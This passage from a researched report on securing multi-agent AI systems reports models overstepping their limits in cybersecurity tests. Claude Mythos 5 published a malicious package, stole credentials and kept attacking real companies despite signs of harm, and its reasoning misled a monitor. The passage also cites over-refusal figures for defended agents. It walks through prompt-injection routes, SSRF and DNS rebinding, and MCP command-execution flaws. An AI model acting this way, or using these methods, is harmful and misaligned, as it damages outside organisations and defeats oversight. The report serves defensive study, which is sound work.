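Each defence worked well in some places and barely at all in others, which is a good reason to combine them. According to the paper, using them together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. However, the rates in the last row average only 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack routes in each category, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent.

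The result for signed messages is also hard to explain. According to the paper, signatures stop three of the four routes between agents. The remaining route floods an agent with text until its original instructions no longer fit in its input, and it succeeded 28% of the time without defences. Blocking the other three completely would therefore leave an average success rate of 7% across all four, not the reported 2.8%. One of those three routes also involves a compromised agent, which could presumably sign its messages validly. The provenance records may have helped, but the study did not test them separately from the signatures.

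Paul and Nandy tested models from 2024 with a fixed set of 50 attack texts per route, and they warn that adaptive attackers may do better. Their input and output checks had a false alarm rate of 2.3%. If this rate applies independently to each message, a job with 15 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Protecting only some agents

Defending every agent can take a lot of resources, so researchers have looked for the agents that are most important to defend. In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three systems whose agents design, write and test software. In their attack, a malicious user asked for an ordinary program with a harmful function hidden inside. This succeeded 93% of the time on ChatDev, 71% on AgentVerse and 45% on MetaGPT. Adding a warning about such code to the agents' instructions lowered these rates by 73, 49 and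 40 percentage points.

Protecting only the agents at one critical stage worked nearly as well as protecting all of them. That stage was testing in ChatDev, coding in AgentVerse and design in MetaGPT. MetaGPT gives the user's request only to the first agent, which may be why its design stage matters most.

The best agents to protect from a malicious user may differ from those that do the most damage if they become malicious themselves. When Wang and colleagues made the agents malicious, MetaGPT was most vulnerable at the coding stage and least vulnerable at the design stage. The defence was only a written warning, tested with one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so stronger defences might work best on different agents.

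Li and colleagues ranked connections instead of agents. In their customer service systems, the most critical fifth of the connections accounted for 59% of successful attacks. To find such connections without staging attacks, the researchers looked at each one's position in the network and measured how much accuracy fell when they removed it or replaced its messages with filler.

Monitoring the top fifth of connections in this ranking prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for a random fifth. Most attacks still got through. The ranking can also help an attacker, since corrupting two top-ranked connections succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 35% for two random ones. The office should therefore keep its ranking secret.

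### The cost in cooperation

Agents that distrust every unusual message are hard to hijack, but they are also hard to work with because they distrust harmless messages too. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They sent one agent a malicious message intended to make the group cause an explosion. In a separate test, they gave agents harmless but odd requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

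Two of the defences were instructions to beware of suspicious messages. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of receiving a malicious message and handling it safely. The active version of each type also encouraged agents to resist the attack's spread, for instance by warning the others.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
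| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions improved security but made agents refuse many reasonable requests. On one version of GPT-4o, active instructions prevented every explosion but cut acceptance from 91.7% to 16.7%. The active vaccine gave the best average security without measurably reducing cooperation. This result is encouraging, but the study used one laboratory, 12 malicious messages and models from 2024 or earlier. Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together.

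Other defences have different drawbacks. In the *ORBIT* tests, a dual-model design summarised all tool output before the main model received it. This lowered the solve rate on coding problems by 9.2 percentage points, with or without an attack. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and completed about as many tasks as before. Making the monitor less strict removed the false alarms but raised the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

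A filter's side effects depend partly on what it does with a suspicious document. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested filters on groups of agents that answered medical questions. The strongest existing filter let 10% to 24% of attacks succeed. A new filter let 4% to 7% succeed and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. It removed just the injected sentences, while two of the older filters left the whole case unanswered. However, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt warn that a filter may delete context that the next agent needs.

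### The poisoned invoice, step by step

The thief's PDF, with its hidden line and new account number, would meet the office's defences in this order:

1. **The email arrives.** Authentication stops a thief who forges the timber supplier's address, but not one who has broken into the supplier's real mailbox. Encryption makes no difference. A patch to the PDF converter could make it ignore white text, but the thief could print the new account number in plain sight.
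2. **The reader agent opens the invoice.** Training and testing make it less likely to obey the hidden line, without ruling it out. A sandbox and narrow permissions stop the reader from making a transfer, but it can still report the wrong account number.
3. **The reader messages the orchestrator.** The signature is valid, and an anomaly detector finds the usual sender and recipient. A separate channel for data, as in multi-CaMeL, keeps the hidden line from becoming an instruction but still delivers the false number.
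4. **The orchestrator saves the number.** If the common memory records that the number came from an outside email, ordinary code can keep it out of the supplier records until a clerk confirms it. Without that label, it looks like any other supplier detail.
5. **Two agents check the payment.** They may both accept the invoice, especially if they run on the same model. A clerk who phones the supplier on its old number would discover the fraud.
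6. **The payments agent requests the transfer.** A token limited to the supplier's recorded account blocks the payment, unless the thief's number has already replaced the real one in the records. In that case, the token itself authorises the theft.
7. **The office discovers the fraud.** Logs and signatures show which agents handled the invoice, and quarantine stops them from passing the number on. Staff still have to find every note, summary and standing approval that came from it, and ask the bank whether it can recover the money.

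## Which problems does no level cover?

The invoice office can check its defences at each step because it controls the whole process. Many systems of agents, however, combine parts from several suppliers, and each supplier may expect another to guard the connections between parts. Three cases from 2026 show what can go wrong at these connections.

### The same flaw in five unrelated servers

Suppose the office's MCP server has a tool that downloads a supplier's price list from any web address the agent gives it. The server runs inside the office's network, so it can reach the invoice database and other machines that outsiders can't. If a hidden line in an invoice gets the reader agent to supply the address of one of those machines, the server sends it a request, and the machine may answer because the request came from inside the network. This attack is called *server-side request forgery*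 (SSRF). On rented cloud computers, attackers often target an internal address that supplies credentials for the company's cloud account.

The fix is to check where a request is going before sending it, but a harmless-looking address can redirect to an internal one. In *DNS rebinding*, a domain name points to a safe machine when the server checks it and to an internal machine a moment later. The server therefore has to check the IP address it connects to, and check again after every redirect.

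*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that five organisations had repaired this type of flaw: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had found all five. Google's server, which connects agents to databases, did not restrict redirects or check numerical addresses. The flaw is now CVE-2026-14540, with a severity of 8.0 out of 10. According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, one that accepted only approved domains and another that fetched any address it received.

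Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* discusses at length the SSRF that can occur when a malicious server gives a *client* a bad address while the client is setting up access. It recommends that clients block internal addresses and check redirects, but the passage sets no matching rules for a server that fetches an address chosen by an agent, which is where these teams went wrong. Even for the version it covers, it is unclear who is responsible. The protocol's security group describes the problem as sitting "at the boundary between the two groups", meaning itself and the group responsible for authorisation.

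### Is "protocol pivoting" a new kind of attack?

Mohiuddin argued in May that the cause was structural. He predicted that, if so, teams that shared no code or owner would all make the same mistake. The JPMorgan case fits this prediction well. The bank had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched the caller's address, so it did not inherit the flaw from that project.

In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Mohiuddin uses the term *protocol pivoting* for a form of *lateral movement* between protocols. Lateral movement means using a system the attacker has already reached to get into others on the same network. In the office, an attacker might get the MCP server to send a request to the internal address where the payments agent receives A2A messages. If the attacker could also choose the contents of the request, and the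 payments agent trusted everything from inside the network, the attacker could use the request to order a payment.

Others see a familiar flaw. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, a series from a security testing company, calls SSRF an old web vulnerability "in new packaging", though it warns that one mishandled address can give an attacker control of a developer's laptop or access to a cloud account. TROOPERS's *Breaking the Control Plane*, a conference talk summary, takes a middle position, describing classic flaws that do more damage inside agent systems because MCP servers often hold working credentials while their owners treat them as developers' tools and rarely write threat models for them.

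The five repairs are good evidence that MCP makes an old mistake easy to repeat, but weaker evidence for a new class of attack. SQL injection also appeared in many unrelated programs and remained one kind of flaw. Mohiuddin was looking for SSRF, so the five cases don't show how common it is. His draft also describes a tool that tests servers by asking them to fetch a harmless outside address, a restricted address, and an address that redirects to a restricted one. The tool has found the flaw in purpose-built test servers, but Mohiuddin leaves trials on real servers for later.

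Only the second step, in which another agent obeys the forged request, could be new. Under the test from Yang and colleagues, the attack belongs to the interaction level only if that step changes the outcome, which it does not when the server simply fetches a password. The office can stop the attack by having the server check addresses or by having the payments agent check who sent each order. However, the server's developer and the agent's developer may each leave the check to the other.

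### A command that runs as designed

In April 2026, OX Security, which sells software security tools, reported a problem with how MCP starts servers on a user's own computer. The host launches such a server as an ordinary program and exchanges text with it through *standard input and output* (STDIO), a basic channel between programs. The host needs a command that names the program, and MCP's development kits pass that command to the operating system. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the connection fails and the host reports an error, but only after the command has run.

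This is harmless when a developer writes the command but dangerous when an application lets someone else supply it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes four ways this happened. OX ran its own commands on six live commercial platforms. It also submitted a harmless test entry to 11 marketplaces for MCP servers, and nine published it.

The flaw is hard to assign to one level. LangFlow, a tool owned by IBM, had a software-level mistake that let visitors configure MCP servers without logging in, and OX found more than 915 copies open to the internet. In the code editor Windsurf, hidden instructions in a web page led the AI assistant to add an entry to its own MCP configuration file. The model wrongly treated a stranger's text as instructions, and ordinary code then ran the new entry's command without the user's approval.

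OX estimated more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The download count is weaker evidence of danger than the six platforms, because a program that always starts the same server is not exposed.

OX asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the development kits. By OX's account, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and regarded checking inputs as the developer's job. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic itself put on record. However, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar position. It says that a malicious local server can already run any code because the user has started it, and that STDIO "is not a sandbox". Whoever installs a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation.

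That policy mainly concerns attacks between a client and a server, whereas in OX's attacks outsiders chose what the client would start. The project's security guidance comes closer to covering these attacks. It requires an application that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact command and get explicit approval. The Model Context Protocol proposal for these rules acknowledged that the specification had not previously addressed the problem.

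Several parties could have prevented the attacks, and each had a reason to leave the job to another:

| Party | What it could do | Why it might leave the job to others |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of MCP | Refuse unlisted commands by default | Starting a program is what the function is for |
| Frameworks such as LangChain | Check commands before passing them on | Only the application's author knows which inputs to trust |
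| Applications such as LangFlow | Keep visitors out of the settings | The designers expected people to run it locally |
| Marketplaces | Review each entry | They host other people's work |
| Users | Read the command before approving it | Some applications never show it |

*The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, reports that Anthropic, LangChain and Microsoft all responded that the behaviour is by design. LangChain held application developers responsible, and the makers of code editors said users must decide which projects to trust.

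OX Security proposed that developers either list the permitted commands in advance or set an option that explicitly marks the program as able to run any command. The application Flowise already allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but in tests OX got round this in one step, because one of the allowed programs can start others. A list in MCP would fail in the same way unless it also restricted what each program may do.

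The second proposal is more convincing. It follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access by default, and reviewers could search a company's code for the option. It would also have moved the decision to the one place all the affected applications share. OX claims it would have "instantly protected millions" of users, but they would first have had to update, and some developers would have switched the option on without thinking.

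### When a supplier moves the boundary

Responsibility can also shift after a customer has built a system. The July 2026 update to MCP dropped sessions and required a newer form of OAuth. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the update's most important effect was to move enforcement from the protocol to the developers and machines that use it.

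SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an analysis by the internet company Akamai, which found that the overhaul removed weaknesses in how connections begin but created new risks. The client now holds information that the server used to keep, and an attacker who alters it may take over a job or read someone else's data. Requests also carry information in both a header and a body. If a firewall checks the header and the server acts on the body, an attacker can send a header that doesn't match the body, even though the firewall and the server may both work as their makers intended.

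The invoice office could therefore install an update that improves MCP and take on a new duty without anyone there knowing. A 12-month deprecation policy gives developers some time to adapt, but someone still has to compare the old division of work with the new one.

### Harm without an attacker

Before it releases a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the model has to find a secret on a machine that belongs to a fictional company. A partner called Irregular built some of these exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

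Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth and published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
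| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, in four runs | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it realised that the target was real |
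| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 obtained credentials from that system and used them to get into the company's database. When Anthropic first contacted the three affected organisations, it reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

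Nobody meant to harm these organisations. The testers wanted an attack on a fictional target, the models kept to that task, and the software library distributed a package as it does for any developer. A network engineer could call the result a configuration error, and a model developer could call it bad judgement.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test. By September, it had also faulted the models for *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing, and for recklessness in pursuing a task.

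The September verdict is based on better evidence. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but continued to attack, stopping only when the signs were unambiguous. In a simulated repeat of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

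The model's poor judgement also made monitoring less effective. Anthropic later ran one of its language-model monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The classifiers that Anthropic runs on its released models would have blocked the attacks, but the testers had switched off such safeguards to measure what the models could do.

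Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment as its one layer of defence. A company-wide security drive that began in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners. Partners must now commit to a list of practices, under which they should confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, make sure the task can be solved, state which systems are in scope, and monitor runs as they happen. Instructions should tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access. A false claim gives the model a reason to explain away what it finds, while an instruction not to use the internet still applies if the configuration is wrong.

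### Records that fit no category

It is unclear where to record such an incident. The CVE list covers flaws in products, but a misconfigured private test is not a product, and the software library had no bug. If someone had filed a report in July calling it a configuration error, other companies would have known to check their networks, but not that a model might ignore evidence of real harm.

The OX case has the opposite problem. OX's table lists ten products, two of which share a CVE number, and has no entry for MCP itself. It marks only three of the ten as patched. Someone who counted CVE entries would find about ten separate flaws where OX sees one design decision, and probably none for the Anthropic incidents. The CVE rules lead to separate entries because each application's maker can fix its own product, even if a change to MCP would have helped them all.

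In boundary laundering, one agent's untrusted text becomes another's trusted instruction. This would be just as hard to record when the two agents have different makers, because each maker could show that its own agent kept to its plan. A useful record would list every supplier involved, what each assumed about the others, and which assumptions were false.

### What guides and laws cover

Several organisations have extended their security guidance to agents. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen and colleagues checked 16 frameworks against a list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's guidance on agents covered the most threats. The frameworks were weakest on data leakage and on *non-determinism*, the tendency of a model to respond differently to the same input. The comparison shows which threats each framework discusses, but not whether following it makes an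 organisation safer.

OWASP's December 2025 list of ten risks for agent applications includes supply chains, unexpected code execution, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and agents that go rogue. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, has separate categories for badly designed trust boundaries, supply-chain failures and insufficient logging. Both guides would have pointed a careful developer towards the problem that OX reported. But a list of risks doesn't settle which supplier has to deal with each one.

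MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It suits cases like a thief steering the office's server to an internal address, but it has no natural place for an incident without an attacker. In August 2025 NIST proposed writing separate sets of security controls for single agents and for multi-agent systems, and in January 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing agents. The controls are meant to adapt NIST's existing catalogue for ordinary systems, which should help organisations that already use it.

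The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of this into law. Article 15 requires *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, including through data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It also requires these systems to cope with errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems, which comes closer to covering the interaction level. But paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the office's agents would probably fall outside Article 15. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

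Article 25 of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The exemption spares volunteers paperwork, but MCP's development kits are also open source, so there may be no written agreement at the boundary where OX found its problem.

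The Anthropic incidents also fit the Act awkwardly. The Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. These were pre-release tests that the testers believed were simulated, but they affected real companies.

### Are these just old mistakes?

Some security specialists doubt that any of these problems needs a new category. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos, McKerchar described the July disclosure as a containment failure. A week earlier, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, McKerchar had drawn the same lesson and argued that security fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome.

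The three cases support much of this view. A server should check an address before connecting to it, an application should not let strangers choose which program to run, and a test that doesn't need an internet connection should not have one. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A company with a limited budget would therefore do better to apply these rules everywhere than to look for an exotic new attack.

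But the old rules depend on knowing which inputs to trust, and agents can change which ones are trustworthy. Developers have usually had good reason to trust a configuration file on the user's own computer, because only the user or a program acting for the user would edit it. In the Windsurf case, that program was an AI assistant that had just read a stranger's web page. The rule about untrusted input still applied, but someone had to notice that it now covered the configuration file.

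Isolation also works only when an agent can do its job without outside access. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a separate test, in which the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.
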